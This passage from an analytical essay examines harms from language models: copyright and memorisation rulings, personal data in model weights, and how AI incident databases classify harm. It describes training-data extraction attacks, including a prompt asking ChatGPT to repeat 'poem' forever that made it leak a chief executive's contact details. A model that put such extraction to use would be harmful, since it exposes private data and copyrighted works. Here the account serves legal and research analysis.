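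General availability can also change what people expect of one another, even when everyone is open about what they do. McIlroy-Young and colleagues imagine a job applicant who rehearses dozens of times with a simulation of the interviewer. Once some applicants do this, those who don't may be at a disadvantage.

### What would remove each problem

These problems differ most in what it would take to get rid of them:

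| Problem | One operator stops using the model | Developers build it differently | Nobody has such a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text taken without consent | No | Yes, with licensed or public-domain text | Yes |
| Badly paid or distressing annotation | No | Pay, yes; distress, partly | Yes |
| Training energy | No | Partly | Yes |
| Energy and water per request | Yes, for its own requests | Partly | Yes |
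| True reports dismissed as fake | No | Hardly | Partly, since liars could still deny them |
| Unprovable authorship | No | Hardly | Mostly, though ghostwriters would remain |

Every "yes" in the table applies only to the future, since nothing listed there restores the blogger's chance to refuse. The energy and water used per request is the only item an operator can prevent by giving up the model. Giving it up may also slightly reduce demand for new models. Whether a single user who keeps using the model shares the blame for the other items is a question about responsibility.

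Paying annotators properly looks affordable. If all 450,000 of them worked 2,000 hours a year, raising their pay from $2.10 to $10 an hour would cost about $7 billion. That is less than 2 per cent of the more than $400 billion that five large technology companies invested in 2025, according to the IEA. Licensing text is harder, because a developer would have to reach agreement with millions of bloggers or do without their writing, which would probably reduce the model's quality. Cleaner power would remove most, but not all, of the emissions from a request, because nearly a third of Google's figure comes from sources other than electricity, mainly making the hardware.

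People have already downloaded the weights of many large language models, so a world in which nobody has one is no longer a realistic option.

### Development choices and the word "always"

One objection to the term "always-present" is that predicting the next token doesn't require a developer to take a blogger's posts or pay somebody $2.10 an hour. Bowman takes a similar view, and Google's energy figures support the objection. Its median prompt used 33 times less electricity in May 2025 than a year earlier, mostly because Google had changed the models. Energy use that falls so far in a year is hardly a fixed property of the technology, and a label that suggests otherwise understates developers' responsibility.

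The label describes the position of an operator with a finished model. The editor can't go back and ask for the blogger's permission, whatever she types and whatever she does with the answer. She can choose a provider that licenses its data or buys clean power, an option the two-step test leaves out, but after that she can't change how the model was made. The developer can't offer the same excuse, because it decided how to make the model.

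Inherent limits are easier to find among the effects of making models widely available. Even if a developer licensed every book and paid every annotator well, a student would still be unable to prove that she wrote her own essay, because models write well, which is what customers want from them. Watermarking the text from every commercial service would reduce the problem, but anyone can run a downloaded model without a watermark. Computing will also always need some energy, though the people who build and run data centres decide how much and from what source.

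A list of harms can also mislead by leaving out the benefits that come with them. Chen and colleagues cite research in which a model running on low-carbon electricity produced a document with about a hundredth of the emissions of a human writer. But using the model lowers total emissions only if the writer's own emissions fall as a result. If she still heats her home and drives to work, the model's emissions add to hers.

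The benefits of language models don't cancel these harms, because they often go to different people, though they still matter to anyone deciding whether to build another data centre or buy a chatbot subscription. When a chatbot helps a patient understand a hospital letter, the annotator with post-traumatic symptoms is no better off. Setting gains against losses makes more sense when both fall on the same person. The time a chatbot saves the blogger may be worth more to her than her posts ever earned, and she might have agreed to that exchange if the developer had asked.

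## Copyright and personal data: is the wrong in the model or in its output?

If a chatbot reproduces a songwriter's lyrics on request, the provider may have wronged her at three points: when it copied the song for training, when the model's weights came to contain it, and when the chatbot displayed it. Courts have had to decide which of these is unlawful, because the answer determines what the provider must do. An output filter can solve the problem if only the display is unlawful, but if the weights are themselves an illegal copy, the filter leaves that copy in place.

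### How researchers detect memorisation

In the simplest test, a researcher who has the training data gives the model a short prompt and compares its answer with the original text. The match has to be long enough to rule out chance, since a model might produce a stock phrase by chance but will not produce three verses of an existing song that way. *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), the Munich Regional Court's judgment in GEMA v OpenAI, cites a 2021 experiment of this kind in which Carlini and colleagues extracted over 600 passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and confirmed with OpenAI that they matched the model's training data word for word.

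The prompt doesn't have to mention the text. Sadeddine and colleagues reproduce a 2023 exchange in which a user told ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever. After about a hundred repetitions, it produced the name, email address and phone numbers of a company's chief executive.

Researchers without the training data can measure how certain the model is of each token in a passage. A common measure is perplexity:

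$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n)^{-1/n}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the passage's $i$-th token after seeing the ones before it. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if each token were a choice between two equally likely options. Memorised text has a perplexity close to 1. A list of the months is just as predictable, so low perplexity alone doesn't prove memorisation, and researchers also look at how distinctive the passage is.

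Whether a passage counts as memorised can depend on how often somebody tries to extract it. If a model gives each correct token in a 50-token verse a probability of 99 per cent, it will produce the whole verse in about 60 per cent of attempts. At 90 per cent per token, the rate is only about 0.5 per cent, so a songwriter who asks once will probably conclude that the model doesn't have her song, even though 1,000 attempts would almost certainly produce it. At 50 per cent per token, it would take about a quadrillion attempts.

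Repetition in the training data seems to be the main cause of memorisation, though Sadeddine and colleagues add that larger models tend to memorise more. A hit song appears on hundreds of lyrics sites, while a blog post may appear on one. Many bloggers will therefore be unable to extract their work from a model, and can object only that it was used without their permission.

### GEMA v OpenAI: the weights as a copy

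GEMA collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers. It sued OpenAI over nine songs, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos" and Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". Its lawyers had asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o simple questions, such as how the chorus of a song went, with web search turned off. The lyrics in the answers were recognisable, but their accuracy varied. For "Männer", the chatbot gave the first four lines correctly, 15 words in all, and added others it had made up.

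OpenAI replied that users can make a chatbot produce almost anything. To demonstrate this, the company gave the chatbot 13 small tasks, such as multiplying six by six and naming Germany's goalkeeper at the 2014 World Cup. The combined answers formed lines from two of the songs. The judges thought this example helped GEMA, whose lawyers had got the lyrics with a few plain questions and no such steering.

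In November 2025 LG München I ruled that the weights of OpenAI's model contained unlawful copies of song lyrics. Under German law, a reproduction is any physical fixing of a work that lets people perceive it, if necessary with the help of a device. The court found that the lyrics were fixed in the model's parameters and that anyone could bring them up with a chatbot and a screen. OpenAI objected that nobody could point to the place in the weights where a song was stored. The court said this didn't matter, since some image files also scatter their information, and an MP3 is a copy even though it discards part of the recording. It added that the lyrics would still count as copied if retrieving them required special knowledge or full access to the parameters.

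OpenAI also relied on an exception in EU law for text and data mining, which allows people to copy works to analyse them automatically for patterns. The court accepted that the exception can cover copies made while assembling a training set. But it held that the exception doesn't cover lyrics that stay in the finished model, whether or not OpenAI meant to keep them, because they serve no further analysis. It concluded that if developers can't prevent memorisation, the exception doesn't allow them to train on copyrighted works at all.

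Jakub Wyczik's guest post for the IPKat blog, *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, argues that the court mistook a by-product of training for copying, which stretches the meaning of "reproduction" and defeats the purpose of the exception. The objection seems stronger for the 15 words of "Männer", which appeared among invented lines, than for songs that the model output nearly whole. The writers of those songs seem to have little reason to care whether the copying was deliberate.

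The court issued separate orders for the model and its outputs, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. A perfect filter would satisfy the order about outputs but not the one about the model. OpenAI had stopped offering GPT-4 in its German chatbot in April 2025, but that didn't end the case, because German law presumes that an infringer will repeat the infringement unless it signs a binding promise backed by a penalty. The judges also refused a six-month grace period. OpenAI had said that training a new model takes six months, but it had known about GEMA's complaint for a year and could also buy a licence. *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, suggests that complying may take a combination of filters, licences and retraining.

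OpenAI appealed, and the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending at Munich's Higher Regional Court. In July 2026, in a case about a music generator, apparently Suno's, the lower court ordered a company to stop copying five songs and a chorus for training, even in the United States (LG München I, 2026). The order applies whether or not the finished model can reproduce the songs. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, GEMA wants licence fees for training, for outputs, and for what users then do with the outputs. These three fees correspond closely to always-present, output-dependent and usage-dependent harm.

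Liability for a model's outputs has a stronger legal basis than liability for its weights. An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable for Gemini responses that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

### Getty Images v Stability AI: weights that hold no pictures

A week before the Munich judgment, the High Court in London reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, complained that Stability AI had used its pictures to train the model without permission. By the end of the trial Getty had dropped its claims about the training and the outputs, which left only an argument about the weights. British law forbids importing or distributing an article that is an "infringing copy", and an imported article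 counts as one if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright.

The High Court agreed with Getty that an "article" can be intangible, such as a file in cloud storage. But it rejected Getty's argument that a model is an infringing copy if its developer made unlawful copies while building it, even if the model never contained a copy. The judge relied on an earlier case about a memory chip, which was an infringing copy only for the fraction of a second that it held copied data. Stable Diffusion's weights were the product of patterns learned from pictures and had never held a picture, so any unlawful copying involved in making them was irrelevant.

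The two courts disagree less than it seems. In London, both sides accepted that the weights didn't store the images, so the judge didn't have to decide how the law treats a model that memorises a work. In Munich, GEMA had chat logs full of lyrics produced by the model. A British court with similar evidence might well find that the weights contain a copy, though it would still have to decide whether "contain" covers text that exists only as probabilities.

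Getty's trade mark claims succeeded in part, because early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes put Getty's watermark on generated images. Mondaq's *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI* explains that Stability, not the user who typed the prompt, was responsible for the watermarks because it controlled the training data. The harm was in the output, and a filter could have prevented it. Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* suggests that Stability might have escaped liability altogether with better watermark filters.

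However, an expert told the court that filtering is fairly reliable when the provider hosts the model but "nearly impossible to enforce" on downloaded software. The judge thought people in Britain might have downloaded Stable Diffusion millions of times.

In December 2025 the same judge gave Getty permission to appeal. She explained in the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025) that the point was new, reasonable lawyers could disagree about it, and it might affect software well beyond AI. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026.

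A win for Getty could force a provider to withdraw a downloadable model from Britain, but perhaps not a hosted one. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that the weights behind Stability's web service are on servers abroad, so nobody imports them when a British user asks for a picture. A provider could stop offering downloads and keep its hosted service running. This would still help rights holders, because filters fail on downloaded models, but it would not affect copies that people already have.

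### Market dilution: harm from outputs that copy nothing

American courts have mostly approached the problem through fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the work. *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Atkinson and Morrison, 2024) reported that most legal scholars thought training was probably fair use and outputs were harder to defend. No court had yet ruled on the point.

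In Kadrey v Meta, decided in June 2025, thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. Judge Vince Chhabria found that Llama couldn't be made to reproduce more than 50 words of any of them, and ruled for Meta. But he thought the authors had neglected a better argument, that Llama could help people flood the market with competing books even if it never copied a sentence. Under this theory, known as market dilution, training can be unlawful because of the combined effect of outputs that are each lawful.

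Suppose 50 writers each sell one gardening guide, and together they sell 10,000 copies a month, or 200 each. Someone then publishes 450 generated guides that sell equally well, and total sales stay the same. Each writer now sells 20 copies. None of the generated guides copies anything, and removing any one of them would barely change each writer's sales.

Under the two-step test, changed as before to cover many texts at once, this harm depends on use. Any useful guide will compete with hers, so better outputs wouldn't help, but publishing fewer of them would. Chhabria's argument nevertheless puts the legal wrong in the training. The law can do this, because one developer may be easier to sue than thousands of anonymous publishers, but a writer would then have to prove that training on copyrighted books made the flood possible or much worse. If a model trained only on licensed and public-domain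 text could write gardening guides just as well, her sales would have collapsed anyway.

The plaintiffs in Kadrey offered almost no evidence of dilution, so Chhabria's remarks about it didn't decide the case. He expected the effect to vary by type of book. Generated romances and spy novels might take many sales from ordinary human-written ones, but few from a famous author whose readers want that author's work.

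Judge William Alsup had rejected the argument two days earlier in Bartz v Anthropic, a case about training Claude on books. He compared it to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well will produce a lot of competing books. Chhabria replied that a child can't turn out countless books at almost no cost, and he is surely right that the scale matters. But Alsup held that copyright protects authors from copying, not from competition, and the scale of the competition doesn't by itself answer that objection. Neither ruling binds other courts.

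In October 2025, Judge Sidney Stein took a more conventional route in the authors' litigation against OpenAI. He let a claim go ahead because ChatGPT's summaries might resemble the novels too closely, but he didn't decide whether this was fair use. A filter could help prevent such summaries, but a competing gardening guide contains nothing a filter could use to identify it as something to block. The remedy for dilution would have to be damages, a licence fee or a different training set.

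Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay about $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 per book, and to destroy the pirated files. It didn't have to retrain or withdraw Claude, because the wrong was building the pirated library.

### Do the weights contain personal data?

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, lets people ask an organisation to correct or erase what it holds about them. If a model has memorised the councillor's private phone number, she could try to use these rights against the chatbot's outputs or against the model's weights. Sadeddine and colleagues say the legal status of such data is still debated.

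Hamburg's data protection authority took the provider-friendly side in a July 2024 discussion paper. It argued that a language model doesn't store personal data, because training breaks names into fragments that don't identify anyone on their own and turns them into numbers that describe how tokens relate to one another. On this view, when a chatbot produces the councillor's number, the law applies to that output, and she can demand that the provider deal with it but can't demand anything about the weights.

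The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, disagreed in its Opinion 28/2024 that December. It said authorities must judge each model separately. A model counts as anonymous only if the chances of extracting personal data from it and of obtaining such data through ordinary requests are both insignificant, considering all the means somebody is reasonably likely to use.

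What an authority can order depends on which view it accepts:

| View | Does the law reach the weights? | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | No | The provider corrects or filters outputs. Unlawful training is a separate violation, and others may still use the model |
| European Data Protection Board, if someone could realistically extract the data | Yes | Fines, limits on use, or deletion of data. If milder measures aren't enough, deletion of the model |
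| European Data Protection Board, if the model is truly anonymous | No | Authorities can still punish unlawful training, but it doesn't make later use unlawful |

The Board also expects an operator that uses somebody else's model to make reasonable checks on whether the developer trained it lawfully. For the local newspaper, that probably means reading the provider's documents, since it can't inspect the training data.

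Hamburg's argument seems to apply equally to a compressed file of phone numbers, which has no readable name in it either, yet few people would say that such a file contains no personal data. The Munich judges rejected nearly the same argument when OpenAI made it about lyrics, though they were applying copyright law. Hamburg's argument is stronger when applied to the typical person in a training set, because unzipping a file recovers every number, whereas a model can reproduce only what it has memorised, which for most people may be nothing.

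The Board's approach allows for both cases, but "insignificant" is hard to define. If each relevant request has a one-in-a-million chance of revealing the councillor's number, a neighbour who asks once will almost certainly not get it, but a million such requests have about a 63 per cent chance of revealing it at least once.

Later decisions have not settled the matter. The Higher Regional Court in Cologne ruled on training in May 2025, when it refused to stop Meta from using public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram to train its models. In September 2025, in a case about coded survey responses, the EU's Court of Justice held that the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another, depending on whether each can realistically identify the people in it. For models, this might mean that weights contain personal data for a provider that can probe them freely, but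 not for a newspaper that can use only a filtered chat interface.

### Removing one song or one phone number

Suppose a court does order a provider to remove a song from a model's weights. Deleting the song from the training data doesn't change the existing weights, and retraining a leading model to remove one song would be far too expensive. But providers replace their models often, and leaving the song out of the next model's training data would cost far less. The provider would have to find every copy, including those on lyrics sites, and the songwriter would have to rely on a filter until the new model replaced the old one.

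Researchers are looking for quicker methods. Sadeddine and colleagues describe attempts to find the parts of a network that relate to personal data, and to edit out particular facts without affecting the model's other abilities. Another technique, differential privacy, limits how much any one record can influence the weights during training. It can prevent leaks but can also make the model less accurate, which might lead it to make more false statements about other people.

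Outsiders also can't easily check whether a provider has removed anything. If the chatbot doesn't output the lyrics, the song may be gone from the model, or a filter may be blocking it. An inspector with access to the model's token probabilities could tell the difference by measuring the perplexity of a verse. If it is still 1.01, the model can still reproduce the song. Anyone can run this check on downloaded weights, but for a hosted model the provider would have to give the inspector access to the probabilities.

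## Other classifications and what incident records show

Researchers classify AI harms differently from the courts and from one another. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gathered 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. Researchers use similar schemes to count incidents, so the choice of scheme partly determines whether the model, its users or its developer appears to be at fault.

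### One false accusation under five schemes

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, divide risks into accidents, misuse and structure. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended. In misuse, somebody uses AI unethically, most clearly when they want to do harm. A structural risk arises because a technology changes people's circumstances and incentives, which can do damage even when the system works properly and nobody misuses it.

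Slattery and colleagues classify each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether it is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. The project's web page, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, includes an "Other" option for each of these, for instance when the cause is ambiguous.

Chen and colleagues sort harms roughly by stage into five groups: pre-deployment, direct output, misuse, effects on society, and downstream applications such as medicine and education. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) describes three layers at which to test a system. The capability layer covers what the system and its parts do in isolation, the human interaction layer covers what happens when people use it, and the systemic layer covers its effects on society, the economy and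 the environment.

Here is how each scheme would probably treat the false conviction in the councillor's profile, which the newspaper published unchecked:

| Scheme | Where the false conviction goes | What would move it |
|---|---|---|
| Output, use or technology | Output and use together | A true profile under a fake byline would depend on use alone |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Accident | It would be misuse if the editor knew the claim was false |
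| Slattery and colleagues | AI or human; unintentional; post-deployment | It would be human and intentional if an opponent had asked for the lie |
| Chen and colleagues | Direct output, as a hallucination | It could be a downstream harm if classed as an error in professional work |
| Weidinger and colleagues | All three layers | Nothing, because each layer is a place to look for the same harm |

The editor's failure to check is hard to place in most of these schemes. She wasn't malicious, so "misuse" seems too strong, but "accident" draws attention to the software. The question of whether a human or an AI caused the harm is also hard to answer, because the model wrote the sentence and a human published it. Answering "Other" would be safe, but it would hide the fact that either the model or the editor could have prevented the harm.

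The three layers avoid this problem because they don't require a single cause. Weidinger and colleagues use misinformation as their main example. In the newspaper case, a capability test would measure how often the model invents convictions, a study of editors would measure how many they miss, and a survey of readers might show whether they still trust local news. All three results would be worth knowing, but the councillor couldn't learn from them what should have gone differently in her case.

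### Harms that change places

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's scheme is the closest to the two-step test, because they also explain their categories by what would have to change. Preventing misuse would mean changing a malicious person's motives or access, and preventing an accident would mean making an engineer more careful or competent. A risk is structural when changing any one person's behaviour would barely affect it. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

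Many always-present problems are structural in this sense. If one provider withdrew its chatbot, a councillor could still dismiss a genuine email as machine-written. But taking a blogger's posts to train a model doesn't fit the classification. The developer took them deliberately, so it wasn't an accident, and it wasn't misuse because the model didn't exist yet. It isn't clearly structural either, because a single developer could have asked her permission. Competition may explain why developers don't ask, but that makes it a cause of the harm, not the harm itself.

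The flood of generated bug reports that curl received counts as structural, since no single sender could have prevented it, but the two-step test classes it as usage-dependent. The two schemes differ here because the test allows changing many texts or uses at once, but not undoing the making of the model.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe also look further back for causes than the two-step test does. They discuss a fatal 2018 crash involving one of Uber's self-driving cars. The car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. Judged only by its last step, the crash looks like an accident, but the reasons for turning the brake off make it look like a structural problem.

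A newspaper might similarly skip checks because its rivals publish faster. The two-step test would identify the missing check as a cause but not the pressure from rivals. This is a weakness in the test, but following causes further back is also a problem, because almost every harm has some competitive pressure behind it. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later essay, warns that a category defined by the importance of structural causes would have vague boundaries.

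Sorting by timing and intent splits the always-present problems differently. A developer takes the blogger's posts before deployment, while the model uses electricity to answer requests after deployment. A politician who falsely calls a true report fake and a fraudster who sends a generated letter are both humans acting intentionally after deployment. The three questions therefore have the same answers for both, even though the fraudster needs a model's output and the politician needs only the public's knowledge that models exist.

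Chen and colleagues list the water used to cool data centres during requests under pre-deployment harms, presumably to keep all the environmental harms together. They discuss hallucination as a direct output and again under medicine and finance, and student cheating under both misuse and education, so adding up the groups would count some harms twice. But a hospital manager can find the medical risks in one place, which is probably more useful to her than categories that don't overlap.

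Always-present problems also appear at every layer of Weidinger and colleagues' scheme. Energy use is measured at the capability layer, and the resulting environmental damage belongs to the systemic layer. Annotators' distress belongs to the human interaction layer, because they have to read what the model produces.

In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) don't consider having many classifications a problem in itself, since a database can use one scheme for causes and another for harms. They worry more about competing definitions of an incident, because legal reporting duties depend on them. Still, readers can easily mistake a count made under one scheme for a count of what another scheme measures.

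### What 499 incidents show

Li and colleagues took their 499 incidents from two databases, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, and classified them by hand. Each incident could have several causes, which they call "failure modes". They found a failure related to use in 301 incidents, or 60 per cent. They found a failure of development and evaluation in 118, of design in 112, and of release in 9.

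It is tempting to read these groups as usage-dependent, output-dependent and always-present harms, with a few left over. The definitions encourage this. Li and colleagues describe design failures as ones that neither safety features nor a better implementation can address, which sounds very much like an always-present problem. But the match is loose, as the individual failure modes show:

| Failure mode | Incidents | Group used by Li and colleagues | Likely result of the two-step test |
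|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 198 | Use | Usage-dependent, and output-dependent too if the system could have recognised the purpose and refused |
| Undisclosed or unwelcome use | 80 | Use | Usage-dependent |
| Improper use, such as unchecked legal work | 23 | Use | Usually both |
| Contested use, where it is unclear whether anyone used AI | 7 | Use | Always-present, if nobody did |
| Hallucination | 56 | Development and evaluation | Output-dependent, often with use as a joint cause |
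| Failure to meet expectations, such as producing gibberish | 36 | Development and evaluation | Output-dependent |
| Weakness against adversarial prompts | 19 | Development and evaluation | Usually both |
| Problematic data collection and use | 86 | Design | Always-present, unless the harm is a leak in an output |
| Poor training data | 25 | Design | Output-dependent |
| Resource demands | 3 | Design | Always-present |

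Poor training data is the clearest mismatch between the classifications. If it leads a chatbot to make every surgeon in its stories a man, the harm reaches a child only through the outputs. Contested use is a mismatch in the other direction, because a false accusation of using a chatbot is an always-present problem.

Moving these two failure modes would leave at most 96 incidents, or 19 per cent, in the always-present class. That is fairly close to the original 112, but partly by chance, because one correction adds incidents and the other removes them.

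The totals also suggest that joint causes are badly under-recorded. The four groups add up to 540, only 41 more than the number of incidents. If every incident has at least one failure mode, at most 41 incidents, or 8 per cent, have failures in more than one group. The true share is surely higher. For example, when somebody asks an app for a fake nude picture of a classmate, the harm depends on the output as well as the use, because the app could refuse. Li and colleagues looked for the issues that contributed "most proximally", and in such a case the obvious choice is the person who made the request.

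Only 219 of the 499 incidents involved systems that produced text. The rest involved images, video, audio or a mixture, and malicious use was the most common failure for each, largely because of deepfakes. Hallucination was common among the text systems. The share of failures related to use is therefore probably below 60 per cent for text alone.

The causes of harm help explain the finding that most victims hadn't interacted with the system. Use-related failures contributed most often to harm to outsiders, while hallucination contributed most often to harm to users. Li and colleagues conclude that tests of a model's capabilities mostly protect the people who use it. Most of the safety tests that Weidinger and colleagues surveyed in October 2023 were at the capability layer. That survey is old, but a test that examines only a model's answers still can't measure whether an editor will check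 them.

Who is harmed also depends on which systems one counts. Li and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, which found that the great majority harmed the person using the system. A person shown in a deepfake, by contrast, has usually never used the software that made it.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative uses a language model to classify every incident in the AI Incident Database. It tags about half of them as intentional, which broadly fits the large number of malicious uses that Li and colleagues found. But it places only 2 per cent of incidents before deployment, whereas Li and colleagues found design failures in 22 per cent. Part of the difference must come from the incidents themselves, since the Initiative's data include older kinds of AI and leave out AIAAIC, which also collects controversies. Another part may come from which date the classifier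 uses. For example, if a developer takes a novelist's books before releasing a model and the novelist's lawsuit makes the news afterwards, a classifier could reasonably choose either date.

### One cause per incident

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,331 incidents involving children and AI of all kinds. It gave each incident one primary failure, so its counts can't show joint causes. It assigned 779 incidents, or 59 per cent, to the circumstances in which people deployed the system, 297 to misuse, 196 to the model's behaviour, and 59 to privacy and data handling. Hallucination accounted for only 47 of the incidents.

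Two examples from Jiao and colleagues show how much a classification depends on choosing a single cause. At a school near Baltimore, a weapons detector flagged a student's bag of chips as a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. They class this as a reliability failure, although they point out that nobody had to confirm the alarm before the armed response. Snap's chatbot, My AI, discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. They class this as a violation of contextual norms, a type of deployment failure, although different replies would have prevented it.

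Violations of contextual norms make up 398 of the 1,331 incidents. If a different output would have prevented all 398, the share of incidents involving the model's behaviour would rise from 15 to 45 per cent. That assumption is extreme, because the category also includes harms that no change in the system's replies would have prevented, but it shows how much the share can depend on how one category is classified.

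Before Jiao and colleagues' coders discussed their disagreements, their agreement on failure modes was 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Researchers conventionally want more than 0.8 before drawing firm conclusions, so Jiao and colleagues treat their findings about failures as provisional.

### Why RealHarm blames the model

In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) appear to contradict Li and colleagues. They attributed 76 per cent of their cases to flaws in the model, 15 per cent to intentional abuse and 9 per cent to technical flaws. Both studies drew on the AI Incident Database, and their results differ so much mostly because of how the cases were chosen.

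The final set contains 68 of the more than 700 incidents reviewed. Each had to be a conversation between a person and a text chatbot, which excluded deepfake videos and cloned voices. The exact conversation, or a large part of it, had to be public. The incident also had to be capable of harming the organisation that deployed the chatbot, by damaging its reputation, exposing it to legal claims or costing it money.

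The requirement for a public conversation probably has a large effect on which incidents are counted. Someone who gets a bizarre answer from an airline's chatbot may post a screenshot, but a fraudster has good reason to keep his prompts private. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 600 of 1,000 incidents are deliberate misuse and 400 are model errors. If the conversation becomes public in 2 per cent of the misuse cases and 10 per cent of the errors, a researcher will find 12 cases of misuse and 40 errors. Errors will then make up 77 per cent of the sample, even though most incidents were misuse.

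Counting only harm to the deployer similarly leaves out harm to other people. If a woman loses her savings because of a generated letter, the case is counted only if a company is also harmed. If a newspaper publishes a chatbot's false accusation against a councillor, the newspaper could be recorded as the victim because of the bad publicity, while the harm to the councillor wouldn't count.

None of the three available causes covers an operator's failure to check an output, so such carelessness will tend to appear as a model flaw. The taking of training data can't appear at all, because it isn't a conversation.

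These rules suit the question Le Jeune and colleagues wanted to answer about what a company should worry about before it puts a chatbot on its website. Because they had the conversations, they could also run each one through ten moderation systems. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 8 of the 68, and Microsoft's flagged 33. Misinformation, which filters are poor at recognising, was the most common problem in the sample. Le Jeune and colleagues warn against treating a sample this small as a quantitative benchmark, so their 76 per cent shouldn't be used to correct the 60 per cent from Li and colleagues, or the other way round.

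### What incident records leave out

Even a perfect classification can only sort the incidents that somebody recorded. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes three things, which one can write as

$$R = E \times h \times s.$$

Here $R$ is the number of recorded incidents, $E$ is how much people use the systems, $h$ is the number of harms per use, and $s$ is the share of harms that reach the database. If twice as many people use chatbots next year and journalists report a 50% larger share of the harms, the count will triple even though each use is as safe as before.

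The share $s$ also varies widely between harms. Ten recorded incidents represent 20 harms if half reach the database, and a million if one in 100,000 does. Comparing two kinds of harm by their incident counts assumes that $s$ is similar for both, which is almost certainly false for a fake video of a president and a blogger's lost advertising income.

Mengesha and colleagues tested their method by estimating how often a chatbot encourages self-harm, or fails to discourage it, when American users seek its support about suicide or self-harm. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Their software estimated that the 2024 entries represented two conversations and the 2025 entries between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of the 2025 conversations must come from three entries that each summarise many cases, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its own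 users. Much of the apparent increase may therefore reflect what organisations chose to disclose in 2025. For this reason, Mengesha and colleagues treat database counts as a lower limit and recommend giving no estimate when the highest plausible figure is more than 100 times the lowest.

Some harms don't enter the records because they aren't events. Both databases that Li and colleagues used define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC adds that it should be sudden. Sidhu and colleagues note that the OECD's wider definition includes "a series of events", but they still list as an open problem how to count a harm that one model spreads across many people. According to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, the MIT tracker's severity scale also misses harms that build up across many incidents, such as job losses, because it rates incidents one at a time.

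Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing conditions" for harms that continue at a low level across a large population, with no clear beginning or end. They cite OpenAI's disclosure that about 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This figure doesn't show how many of them ChatGPT harmed, since many would have been unwell anyway. That number can't be found in an incident database either, because it has no entry for someone who gradually becomes more isolated. Jiao and colleagues describe the case of a 14-year-old who talked to a Character.AI chatbot for months, which is in the records because he died.

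Different replies might have helped in such cases, so not all slow harms are always-present problems. Gomez and colleagues propose monitoring them the way banks monitor fraud, by measuring the usual rate and raising an alarm when it changes abnormally, because an alarm for every case would sound constantly. This could work for conversations, since providers hold the data, but they would first have to agree on what to measure. It would do little for the blogger, whose loss happened once, before there was a service to monitor.

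Victims also have to know that they were harmed before they can report it. Sidhu and colleagues observe that providers may be unable to detect diffuse effects, which leaves detection to the people affected. A blogger can't report that a developer used her posts if the developer never disclosed it. An Airbnb host who loses bookings because guests suspect that a machine wrote her profile sees the empty dates in her calendar but not the reason for them.

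News coverage distorts the records further. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that databases over-represent large companies in the English-speaking world. Counts can also be too high if incidents are counted twice. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) combined 9,705 news articles from three databases and found that the same incident may appear in more than one database.

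Compulsory reporting won't fill these gaps soon. According to Mengesha and colleagues, only the European Union and California had laws requiring reports of AI incidents as of May 2026, with New York due to follow in 2027. California's law targets catastrophes, with thresholds such as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over a billion dollars of damage. The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader and includes serious harm to the environment, but it still requires an incident or malfunction, so it doesn't cover the power a data centre uses in normal operation.

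Low incident counts are therefore not much evidence of how large the always-present problems are. Li and colleagues found only three incidents involving resource demands, and Jiao and colleagues found two environmental harms among 1,331 incidents, although every request uses electricity. OpenAI's mass transcription of YouTube videos counts as one incident, and so does one lawyer's motion with invented citations. Some of the always-present problems may be small, but to find out, researchers have to measure them directly, with electricity meters, surveys of annotators' pay and experiments on how voters respond to false denials.

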